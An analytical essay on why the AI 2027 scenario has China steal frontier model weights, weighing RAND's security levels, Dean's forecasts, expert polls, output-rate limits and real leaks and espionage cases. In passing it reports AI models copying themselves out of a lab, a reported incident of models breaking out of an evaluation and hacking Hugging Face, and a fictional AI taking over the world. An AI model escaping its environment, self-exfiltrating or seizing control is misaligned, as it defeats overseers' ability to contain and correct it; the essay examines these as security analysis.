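Weight theft is the main way a rival catches up in only two of these five texts, AI 2027 and its variation, which are hardly independent of each other. Aschenbrenner reserves it for his worst case. In the Centre's rows, the one country that tries it fails, and the Chinese companies in Anthropic's text catch up by other means. Algorithmic secrets spread in every text except Anthropic's, sometimes simply because someone who knows them takes a new job.

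## Why do the authors choose theft over open release or independent replication?

The authors choose theft because they expect the best models to be secret, and they expect a rival who trains its own to finish too late. Neither Aschenbrenner nor the team behind AI 2027 argues the whole case in one place. Pieced together from both, it needs five assumptions:

1. The leading company keeps its best model in-house, so nobody can download it.
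2. The leading companies no longer publish their methods, so rivals who work alone fall further behind.
3. China has too little compute to train an equal model quickly, but enough to run one.
4. Progress is so fast that an equal model is of little use if it arrives six months late.
5. States make AI a top priority for their spies.

China has reason to steal algorithmic secrets because they are no longer published, and to steal weights because it is short of compute and can use a finished model without training one itself.

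### Nothing worth downloading

In AI 2027, OpenBrain decides in January 2027 not to release Agent-2, and in May it still has no near-term plans to release Agent-2 or Agent-3. If it had published Agent-2's weights, or if another company had published an equally good model, Chinese intelligence would have had no reason to use its one chance to steal a copy.

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post giving his own opinions and not the team's, Scott Alexander explains why open models matter so little to the story. He puts the best open models a year or two behind the leading companies, and the story's intelligence explosion also takes a year or two, so open models are only somewhat better than the best AI of 2025 when the leaders pass human level. He also thinks companies won't release many models during the explosion, because they'd rather spend the resources on going faster.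 He expects AI hacking to scare governments early, which would put pressure on companies like Meta and DeepSeek to stop publishing models until they are sure nobody can adapt them for hacking.

This argument depends on the size of the gap. DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, puts its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. DeepSeek has an interest in reporting a small gap, and it can't test models that other companies keep in-house. But if the gap were three months, a state could wait that long and download roughly what it would otherwise have to steal.

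Dean also expected American companies to care less about security in 2025 because DeepSeek had brought open models closer to the frontier. He expected Chinese companies to stay open for as long as they were behind, because sharing ideas with each other would help them more than it would help the Americans. In his forecast, China clamps down on its researchers in 2027, once the theft has brought it close to the frontier and given it something to hide, and this ends much of the openness on the Chinese side.

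Keeping the weights in-house doesn't prevent distillation. In July 2027 OpenBrain publicly releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and outperforms the typical OpenBrain employee. Terrorists can't do much with it while it runs on OpenBrain's servers, because its safeguards are hard to bypass. DeepCent wouldn't need to bypass them, because it could open accounts under other names, ask the model ordinary research questions and train on the answers. The story doesn't explore this possibility, though by August DeepCent is two months behind and short of ways to catch up.

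### Methods that stay in the building

Aschenbrenner puts the most emphasis on the end of publishing. In his account, companies published nearly everything until about 2022, which is why many of them had fairly good models in 2024. Since then, the leading companies have stopped publishing, and universities contribute little to the methods used at the frontier. He therefore expected wider gaps between companies, between countries, and between closed and open models. If he were wrong and rivals kept finding the same methods independently, a stolen method would save them a few months at most, and the race would depend more on who had the most chips.

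AI 2027 depends less on secrecy. DeepCent's methods fall behind mainly because its weaker models speed up its research less, which would happen even if every lab published its methods. The two breakthroughs behind Agent-3 also have public origins. One lets a model reason in long lists of numbers instead of written words, and AI 2027 cites a 2024 paper from Meta as an example. The other is iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers use much more compute to get better answers out of a model, train a new model to give those answers with less compute, and repeat. According to AI 2027, the Go program AlphaGo learned this way years earlier.

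DeepCent's engineers could have read about both ideas, but they wouldn't know how OpenBrain got them to work in a frontier model. The team thought that no leading company had yet used the first idea in its frontier models, probably because it made training less efficient for a small gain. A spy could mostly tell DeepCent that the idea is now worth using and how OpenBrain made it work. That would save DeepCent some failed experiments, which matters a lot when chips are scarce, but it's less valuable than the secret recipe Aschenbrenner has in mind.

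### Enough chips to run it

The claim that China can't train an equal model is not obviously true. In mid-2026 the group of companies around DeepCent controls nearly half of China's AI compute, the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s. An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, assuming it reaches 40% of its rated speed, so the group could do about 5 × 10²⁵ operations a day. AI 2027 gives Agent-1 a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take the group about eleven weeks. A run of 10²⁸, the largest that OpenBrain's new data centres are meant to handle, would take over six months.

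By the story's numbers, China could train a model like Agent-1, and eventually a larger one. But it would have to put every chip into a single run, which is hard with a mixture of chip types and would leave none for experiments or for serving customers. With so little compute, replication would be so slow that OpenBrain would have moved on by the time China finished, making the effort useless.

Running a model takes much less compute than training one. In June 2027 OpenBrain uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3. DeepCent has about half as much compute, so it could run the same number of copies of a similar model on about 12% of its chips. A stolen model would give DeepCent as many AI researchers as OpenBrain, but far fewer chips for their experiments.

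The story would change if China had more compute or much less. With more, DeepCent could train its own models and arrive about half a year late, as the other American companies do. Aschenbrenner thinks China can build enough chips and power stations, which is a large part of why he worries about stolen methods before stolen weights. With far less compute, China, like Russia, would have little use for anything it stole.

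### Six months is too long

In AI 2027, a six-month lag represents more progress as AI speeds up research. When DeepCent is six months behind in mid-2026, OpenBrain is working 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, so the gap represents about nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. In July 2027 the other American companies are also about six months behind OpenBrain. By then OpenBrain has spent two months at three times the normal speed, about three at four times and one at ten times, so the gap represents about 28 months of ordinary progress. In August, American defence officials seriously consider whether AI might be so good at cyberwarfare that a six-month lead in AI would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless."

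Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours how growth rates affect a lead in AI. If every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the strongest and the next strongest stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead keeps growing. Suppose one could measure capability with a single number that doubles every year. A company six months ahead would always be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If the number came to double every month, the same six-month lead would make it 64 times as capable.

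If progress is slow, this reason for theft disappears, because China could train its own model six months late and lose little. The forecasters themselves think slow progress is possible. They describe AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything within 2027, but add that this could plausibly take up to five times as long. It would then take five years, and six months would be a tenth of that period instead of half.

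In the spring of 2026 the AI Futures Project brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The new date is an earlier estimate of when the acceleration might start, but whether theft is a better route than replication depends on how fast AI progress becomes after that.

### How much do the spies have to care?

Aschenbrenner expects AI to become the first priority of every intelligence agency, with billions of dollars and thousands of people devoted to getting into American companies. In 2024 he didn't think China was making that much effort yet. He took some comfort in this because American security only had to stay ahead of China's actual effort. In AI 2027, China increases its effort in mid-2026, when the General Secretary commits to AI and the intelligence agencies step up their plans.

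The theft of Agent-2 may not need so much commitment. OpenBrain has only SL3 security at the time, which RAND designed to stop criminal gangs and insiders. RAND ranks a standard operation by a leading cyber power one class above those attackers, so it might be enough. Making the theft a top priority would matter more the second time, after the company had raised its defences.

But the theft happens only if Chinese leaders want the weights. If they had gone on treating AI as one industry among many, their spies would have kept collecting algorithmic secrets, as they do throughout the story, but DeepCent would have fallen further behind. OpenBrain's main rivals would then have been other American companies. As of mid-2026, the forecasters had seen no sign that the real China had begun a national AI effort like the one in the story.

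### Does everyone else stand still?

Vitalik (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepts the story's dates for the sake of argument but objects that it gives the leading AI "godlike" powers while leaving everyone else's abilities roughly where they were. In the story, cures for cancer and ageing exist by 2029, yet in the "race" ending an AI called Consensus-1 takes control of the world and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. He asks why people who can cure ageing still have no defence against a virus.

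He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, fast testing by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop every airborne disease known today, including measles. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put lamps, filters and sensors in our buildings.

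His argument bears on espionage, though he isn't writing about it. He thinks defence is hopeless precisely in worlds where nobody even roughly keeps up with the leading actor. He therefore sees the spread of capability as a protection, and thinks people who oppose open models on principle are taking a bigger risk than they realise. He doesn't conclude that speeding up the frontier is good as long as one publishes the results. In AI 2027, the rival state steals a frontier model from an American company, so the same spread looks like a disaster.

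The objection isn't quite fair to the story's main characters, since DeepCent does keep up and the other American companies are only half a year behind. It applies better to the story's portrayal of the rest of the world, where hospitals, networks and governments hardly change.

Kokotajlo (2025), commenting in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, saw no contradiction, because he imagined that during 2028 the leading companies and their AIs buy up, join or crush their competitors. The new technologies then come almost entirely from AIs that OpenBrain and DeepCent built and that no longer serve human goals. He thought the story hadn't spelled this out, so the critic hadn't overlooked it. He agreed that hostility to open source becomes riskier and that it was wrong to see one dominant AI as the only way forward. He also invited his critic to write a rival scenario of a few pages, and predicted that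 the critic would struggle to explain who builds the defences and when.

Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson mainly disagree about whether six months behind the front is too far for a trustworthy AI. Kokotajlo thinks an AI that far behind would probably lose. He'd be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the front, but at least one of them would still need an AI it could trust, and he expects that making one would delay the company by more than three months. Davidson replied in the same thread that six months seems fine, since an AI that wants to take over must first wait years for factories and other physical infrastructure.

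The value of theft also depends on how much a six-month lag matters. If Davidson is right, DeepCent didn't lose much by being six months behind in 2026, and it could have trained its own model instead of relying on one risky theft. If Kokotajlo is right, China has good reason to steal, but open models that trail by six months won't protect anyone. Six months could decide the military contest but not the spread of medicine or air filters, in which case the argument for theft rests mainly on hacking and weapons.

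### What a story needs

Some of the reasons for the theft may be about storytelling rather than China. A scenario told month by month needs dated events and a small cast, and a theft provides both. It happens on one morning in February 2027, with a thief, a victim and an alarm. It also gives the White House a reason to put its own people into OpenBrain. Thousands of companies slowly getting better at using open models would be harder to fit into an entry for a single month.

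The forecasters acknowledge some of this pressure to simplify. They wrote in AI 2027 that they wanted to be as concrete as possible "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures." They invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company, and they gave the Chinese industry a single leading company. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the bioweapon ending, and explained that the team had been under pressure to keep things simple and short. He was talking about the ending, and didn't say that the theft was also a simplification.

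They also credit the roughly 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis by playing those involved. The exercises forced the team to be much more concrete than usual, and the team believes they gave it a better sense of the strategic landscape. Such games probably favour theft, because a player acting for China has to do something each turn and stealing the model is an obvious move. But this is a guess, since the team describes the exercises only in general terms and it's unclear how often players chose to steal.

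Dean based the security forecast on RAND's security levels, with anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops as further evidence. He used these to estimate when OpenBrain's defences would be too weak to stop a Chinese attack, and so when a theft could happen. Alexander lists five supplements to the scenario, on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security, but none on open models. The team doesn't say so, but having a detailed forecast for theft and none for open models may have made a theft easier to write than an open model catching up.

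Still, the story form doesn't fully explain the choice of theft. Aschenbrenner feared Chinese theft too, and he wrote essays, not stories. The Centre for Future Generations did write stories, with dates and characters, but in them capability spreads mostly because researchers change jobs or a company publishes its weights. The needs of a story explain the exact timing of the theft better than they explain why China relies on spies.

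### Los Alamos and the file

All these writers also have the atomic bomb in mind. Aschenbrenner asks his readers to imagine the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, compares superintelligence to a nuclear monopoly. He says a country about to come second must either give in or try something desperate, such as attacking American data centres. He doesn't mention theft there, although it would be a less violent way to avoid coming second.

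The nuclear comparison fits algorithmic secrets best. Before the war, nuclear physicists published their results, much as AI companies did until recently, and many of them disliked Szilard's campaign for secrecy. Niels Bohr told him and his friends that secrecy must never be introduced into physics. Fermi lost his temper over it before he agreed to hold back his graphite measurement. That measurement would have shown the Germans their own error, and it could be passed on in a sentence. A training trick can be just as short and save as much work.

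But the Germans could also have found the mistake by measuring again, and Fermi's silence mattered because they didn't correct it. In AI, several companies in both countries run similar experiments, so one company's wrong result is less likely to mislead a whole country for years.

A country that already has chips can use stolen weights much sooner than a stolen weapon design. Soviet spies at Los Alamos passed on the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union had to build a reactor and a chemical plant to make the plutonium before it could test a close copy in August 1949. In AI 2027, DeepCent has the stolen model running well after about a month because it already owns the chips, which play the role of the plutonium but can be reused for other work. Stolen weights are therefore closer to Aschenbrenner's duplicate bombs than to a blueprint, unless the country that gets them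 lacks chips.

Even the duplicate bombs are an imperfect comparison. A bomb from 1945 could still have destroyed a city in 1955, whereas OpenBrain overtakes Agent-2 within about a month. But a stolen model can run in as many copies as there are chips for and help design its successor, while a bomb explodes only once. The value of stolen weights therefore depends on how quickly the thief uses them, which matters much less with a warhead.

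Dean assumes that about 0.5% of the staff with access to OpenBrain's best secrets are leaking them to the other side, roughly the share of spies he finds among the thousand most important people on the Manhattan Project. He assumes the rate rises to 1% in 2026, when he expects about 2,000 people to have access, which implies around 20 leakers. One programme from the 1940s is a thin basis for a forecast. The US Army ran its security, so a young company with an office in San Francisco could easily do worse. The company could also do better if fewer of its employees sympathise with Beijing than Manhattan Project staff did with Moscow.

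## How good is the evidence that a state could and would steal frontier weights?

There is fairly good evidence that a leading state could steal a frontier model from an American company, though nearly all of it is expert judgement. The evidence that a state would do so by a particular year is thin, and the main item is a poll of 27 people at a workshop in Berkeley. AI 2027 assumes that China steals only one model, though its authors nearly wrote a second theft into the story.

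### What RAND's experts thought attackers could do

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the OC and SL scales in 2024, is the most thorough study of whether a state could steal frontier weights. Fourteen of its 32 experts worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six worked on information security in government, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

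RAND collected 38 methods that could help someone get at a model's weights. It found that attackers had already used most of them against real computer systems, though usually the target wasn't an AI model. It also included some that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts vouched for although the evidence wasn't public.

For each method and class of attacker, the experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%). RAND showed them its draft scores, asked for corrections and then held workshops where they could debate one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to pick the scores they disagreed with. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, since some experts gave ranges or comments that it couldn't average.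 If an expert thought an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out, RAND disregarded the objection.

The table counts the methods in each category that scored 4 or 5, meaning a chance of at least 60%. No method scored that high for amateurs (OC1).

| Category | Methods | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Stealing or guessing credentials | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
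| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Methods specific to AI | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Physical access | 7 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Suppliers | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bribery, extortion and planted staff | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| All | 38 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

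Five more attack methods are promising for an ordinary state operation (OC4) than for a criminal syndicate or an insider. Another eleven are promising for a top-priority operation (OC5), and six of those involve physical access or human spies. Nine methods get the lowest score for every attacker below the state level and a higher score for states, though RAND's text counts eight. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against these nine methods.

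RAND counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained, so these scores aren't the chance that a state gets the weights. If a theft takes four steps and each has a 70% chance of working, the whole theft works only 24% of the time. But a state can prepare more than one method for each step, and with two independent methods per step the chance rises to 69%. RAND didn't make this calculation, and real methods aren't fully independent, but the same scores can make a theft look unlikely or probable depending on how one combines them.

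The scores probably exaggerate how easy it would be to steal from an AI company, because RAND assumed the target was an average tech company at SL1. They may also be too low, because a study based on known attacks misses the ones that stay secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the public never learned about the vast majority of top state attacks they knew of. States also reuse tools they have already paid for, so attacking one more company costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

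The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals, but much less about states. They also disagreed widely about physical access, suppliers and human spies, where a top-priority operation gains most. Some thought that the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought that no system could ever be a serious obstacle to an OC5 operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, which others thought unnecessary or impossible. RAND's own view was closer to the pessimists'. It wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

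The scores describe 2024, and AI may since have made some of these methods easier. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of a group that wants to make SL5 possible, mentions that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find an unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. RAND gave a lone professional only a 20–40% chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw during an attack, which may now be too low. But companies can use the same models to find their own flaws first, so it's unclear which side has gained more.

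### Dean's timetable

Dean used RAND's scale to forecast how secure the weights of the two companies in AI 2027 would be. His forecast also includes the size of a frontier model's file.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain (WSL) | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 5 |
| DeepCent (WSL) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 5 |
| File size (terabytes) | 1 or 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

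Dean expected American companies to stay near WSL2 until 2026 because they benefit from giving many employees access to the weights. He assumed about 1,000 people at a leading company worked with them in late 2024. In his forecast, models become useful enough for AI research in 2026 that the companies start to restrict the fast connections out of their data centres. DeepCent's security starts near zero, since it publishes its models, and improves quickly once the Chinese state takes over and begins to fear American sabotage. After the theft of Agent-2, the American government needs about a year to get OpenBrain from WSL3 to WSL5.

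OpenBrain is therefore about halfway between WSL3 and WSL4 when China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, so the theft is fairly plausible if one accepts the timetable. Dean gives reasons for the general trend, but we can't tell from them whether OpenBrain would be at WSL 3.3 in December 2026 rather than, say, 2.8 or 4. The theft would be much less plausible at 4.

Some of the numbers don't fit together:

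- AI 2027 says that the stolen file is about 2.5 terabytes, while Dean gives 8 terabytes for December 2026 and 10 for April 2027. AI 2027 describes the model as five trillion numbers in "half precision", which normally means two bytes each. That would make 10 terabytes, four times the story's figure. At the same transfer speed, an operation of just under two hours would take nearly eight.
- Dean defines his weights levels by whether a thief can copy the file in under two months. An 8-terabyte file would then have to leave at 4 terabytes a month, but his table gives 2.5 for December 2026. For December 2025 it gives 1 terabyte a month where the definition implies 2.
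- His text expects OpenBrain to reach the top level for algorithmic secrets in 2028, but his table has it there in December 2027.
- The size of the December 2024 file is 1 terabyte in one table and 2 in another.

Most of these slips hardly matter to the forecast, but the file size does, because OpenBrain later relies on its model being too big to copy quickly.

### Two polls and what Dean made of them

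Dean polled security professionals at a workshop on November 16, 2024, at FAR.Labs, a shared office for AI safety researchers in Berkeley. Of the 27 people who answered, 21 (78%) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78% is the share of respondents who thought a theft more likely than not, rather than an estimate of its probability. The result would have been the same if everyone who agreed had put the chance at 55%.

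The question is also broader than the story, because it counts the theft of any American frontier model by any state, as late as 2029. Dean reports no question about how likely a theft is by early 2027, or about whether China would get the leading company's best model.

If the 27 answers had come from a random sample of security professionals, the true share agreeing would probably be between 59% and 89%. But they came from people at a workshop on AI security, who are more likely than their colleagues to think that AI companies need more security. They may be right, and they probably know more about the subject than most people, but we can't tell from the poll how much of their agreement comes from that knowledge and how much from who chose to attend.

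Dean held the second poll on Zoom on January 23, 2025, with 10 participants. He lists a response rate of 90%, so there may have been only nine answers. This time he asked for probabilities and reported the averages but not their spread. With 10 answers, one person changing theirs from 20% to 70% would raise the average by five points.

| Question in the January 2025 poll | Average answer | What Dean put in the forecast |
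|---|---|---|
| If a state steals American frontier weights in 2027, will the US government find out in under a month? | 46.9% | It finds out within four weeks |
| If it learns that China stole a model that gets full marks on a test of hacking, will it raise security to SL5 within six months? | 32.8% | Reaching SL5 takes about 12 months |
| Will the Stargate cluster, OpenAI's huge data centre project, or one of similar size meet SL5 before 2028? | 41.5% | OpenBrain reaches WSL5 around the end of 2027 |
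| Will 200 top researchers in an American government project include a foreign spy or someone under coercion? | 51.0% | One is still there in August 2027 |
| Would a Chinese project of the same kind include one? | 31.7% | The last one is gone by May 2027 |

Dean explains most of these choices in footnotes. He raised the 46.9% and the 41.5% because in the story AI progresses faster and the government is more involved than people usually expect. That is reasonable, since a government would presumably work harder on security after China stole a model. He also lowered some answers. The poll implied that DeepCent's best AI would have about a 50% chance of copying itself out by December 2027, and he cut this to 10% because DeepCent has WSL5 by then.

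Each of these choices is defensible by itself, but they are much less likely to all come true. If early detection and SL5 by 2028 were independent, the poll's numbers would give a 19% chance of both. Raising each to 60%, for the reasons Dean gives, would still give only 36%. The polls support the claims that a theft is likely this decade and that SL5 is very difficult to reach. In the first poll, 17 of the 27 people thought no company would reach SL5 without legal pressure and government help, and only 6 thought the government could do it in under six months with a budget of more than $100 billion. But the polls don't show that events would happen in the order or at the speed the story describes.

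The best argument that a state would try to steal weights may be that theft is cheaper than training. A standard state operation costs up to $10 million on RAND's scale and a frontier model costs hundreds of millions to train, so the theft would pay for itself even if only one attempt in twenty succeeded. A top-priority operation can cost up to $1 billion, so the case for one depends more on military value than on money saved. The state also has to consider the risk of retaliation and whether an open model will be nearly as good in a few months. These two concerns might make a state delay the theft, but they would hardly stop its spies from preparing for it.

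States keep successful operations secret, so the lack of a publicly known case of a state stealing frontier weights is only weak evidence that none has tried.

### Why does China steal only one model?

In AI 2027, China doesn't steal Agent-3, because OpenBrain limits how fast data can leave its data centres. This works because a model's weights are far larger than the text it produces, so a company can set a limit that lets the model's answers through but would make copying the weights take months. A thief might still break in, but would have to stay unnoticed until the copy was complete.

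In AI 2027, Agent-3 is a file of about 10 terabytes, and another theft like the first would take over three months. Moving that much data in 90 days implies a limit on outgoing traffic of about 1.3 megabytes a second. That could still carry roughly 300,000 tokens of text a second, or about one and a half for each of the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 that OpenBrain runs in March 2027, and most of their work never has to leave the building.

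At the same limit, a file a quarter of the size would take about 23 days to copy out. OpenBrain could restore the 90 days by cutting the limit to about 0.3 megabytes a second, but it would have to know that the smaller file existed. In the forecast, frontier models shrink after April 2027 as better methods achieve the same ability with fewer weights. The 5-terabyte model of December 2027 would take 45 days at the original limit, less than the two months in Dean's definition.

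In AI 2027, limiting output does relatively little harm to OpenBrain's research. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about this, with some saying that a limit was extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, and others that it was ineffective and would do severe harm. The harm depends largely on whether a company trains its models in one place. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, and sending a 10-terabyte update between sites once a day would need ninety times the speed that the limit allows. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose a physical limit of this kind around any system that holds the weights, with larger transfers going by encrypted disks. They admit that this might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. OpenBrain could keep private links between its own sites, but Thiergart and colleagues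 aren't sure that anyone can secure long-distance links against a state.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who commented on AI 2027 before it came out, doubted that a limit would be enough. He thought China would probably have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. AI companies had begun to train smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and he expected distillation could compress models further than he had once assumed. Because China already has Agent-2 in the story, it might need to steal only what later training had added, which might fit into a much smaller model. The security forecast leaves out this possibility. Greenblatt thought including it would make a moderate difference and that a single theft was still plausible. Only three main models exist in the story before security becomes very good in December 2027, which leaves little time for operations that take months.

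One of the authors answered that a second theft had been "a toss up" when they wrote the story. As he remembered it, they decided against it for two main reasons. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder and slower. China was also only two to three months behind throughout 2027, so stealing another model wouldn't have been worth the extra effort.

The second reason works if the copy takes 90 days. A theft of Agent-3 that began in April would finish in July, and DeepCent, by then about two months behind, would receive a model three months old. If the copy took 23 days, China would have the model in early May, when OpenBrain's research is running at about four times its normal speed and a month's advantage matters a lot. So the decision in AI 2027 depends heavily on how far someone could shrink Agent-3 without losing what makes it valuable, which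 AI 2027 doesn't estimate.

AI 2027 relies on American intelligence to notice the preparations for a top-priority Chinese operation, and doesn't claim that the limit would stop one. That is optimistic so soon after the same agencies missed the preparations for the first theft, though they are on high alert by then.

### How secure are the companies now?

The companies don't publish a tested security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. In December 2024 Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2, mainly because they weren't ready for insider threats, and thought Google might have reached WSL3. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated it publicly. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights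 on their laptops. RAND's SL2 measures allow weights only on servers, so a company that tolerated this hadn't finished SL2.

The companies' own statements don't suggest that their security is any better. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compares these statements. OpenAI doesn't say which attackers it can withstand, and the post guesses that it is slightly above SL2. Google DeepMind claims SL2, which the post finds credible but inadequate. xAI claims that motivated non-state attackers couldn't steal its critical model information, which would be roughly SL3. The post finds that claim very implausible.

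Estimates from 2026 are a little higher. RAND's July 2026 study of algorithmic secrets says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, though this is not a measurement. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. It also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but SL3 is supposed to cover suppliers too, so the incident casts doubt on the rating. When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario a few months later, it did not think the leading companies had reached SL3.

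These estimates differ by about one level, and most of them are informal judgements by people who want the companies to do more. None of them puts a typical frontier company at SL4. A standard operation by a leading intelligence service would therefore have a real chance against any of the companies, and this is the strongest support for the claim that a state could steal a frontier model today. But the estimates aren't independent of the feasibility scores, since they all use RAND's scale, which comes from the same interviews as those scores.

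AI 2027's date for SL5 looks too early. OpenBrain reaches it at the end of 2027, whereas Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. Their draft, which acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, concentrates on the parts that take years, such as secure buildings and chips that can protect a model even when the computer around them is compromised. Current AI chips can't fully do this. The draft also doesn't settle whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government. If the theft moves to about autumn 2027, as the slower pace of real events suggests, it would come before any company could have SL5, even on the draft's schedule.

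## How has frontier capability actually spread so far?

As of late 2026, advanced AI has spread mainly through open-weight releases, many of them by Chinese companies that also appear to have improved their models by distilling American ones. Nobody has publicly shown that a state stole a frontier model's weights. The clearest proven theft of secrets took place at Google and concerned chips and data centres. AI 2027 sets its weight theft in 2027, so this record does not refute it.

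### Two leaks and five letters

Both leaks that RAND counted started with people who had permission to use the model. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a link that let anyone download them. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unfamiliar model to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive said it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer. Neither leaker had to get past the kind of defences that RAND's scale describes. The companies didn't lose much, since both already gave models away, and Meta published LLaMA's successor a few months later.

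Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face. Breaking into another company's servers is one of the skills a model would need for self-exfiltration in Dean's sense, though this incident wasn't a case of it.

*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Alper) describes many reported cases of distillation but few known cases in which malicious actors stole weights. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. In the letters, which Reuters saw, he asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for details of their defences.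 He warned that China could wipe out the American lead with a click if it stole an advanced model.

Even a company's full answers would leave out any attempts it didn't notice. But a long list of serious attempts would still show that states want the weights, which nobody outside the companies and the intelligence agencies can currently confirm.

### What can silence show?

Hearing of no theft is stronger evidence that none happened if thefts usually become public. Suppose someone initially thought there was a 30% chance that a state had stolen frontier weights by late 2026. If nine in ten thefts became public, hearing of none should lower that estimate to about 4%. If only one in five did, the estimate should fall to about 26%.

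The second case is probably closer to the truth. Respondents to Dean's second poll gave the American government slightly less than an even chance of noticing a theft within a month, and a government or company that notices may have good reasons not to tell the press. If the government noticed half of all thefts and announced half of those, the public would hear of one in four, and the 30% would fall to about 24%. These numbers are illustrative, but it's hard to choose plausible ones that make the lack of public reports strong evidence against a theft.

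The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic observed MiniMax, a Chinese developer, distilling Claude to train a new model. When Anthropic released a newer Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax very probably didn't have the weights, because with them it could have generated the answers on its own chips, without fake accounts or the risk of being detected and cut off.

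This argument covers only the companies. An intelligence service could keep a stolen model for its own hackers, or for a government laboratory that doesn't publish. But a theft like the one in AI 2027 is meant to help a company's research, and nothing in the public behaviour of the leading Chinese companies suggests that they have received a stolen model.

### The engineer who copied Google's data centres

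Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account for about a year, starting in May 2022. According to American prosecutors, he copied material from the files into the notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile, he discussed a senior job with one Chinese technology company and founded another, and he told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's.

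Prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires intent to benefit a foreign government. A jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen counts in January 2026.

Ding took more than two thousand pages describing Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The pages didn't include a model or a recipe for training one. They would help a company use its chips well, which is valuable in China, where chips are scarce, and DeepCent faces roughly this problem with its mixture of chips after the theft of Agent-2. But they are fairly different from the algorithmic secrets that Aschenbrenner expected to decide the race.

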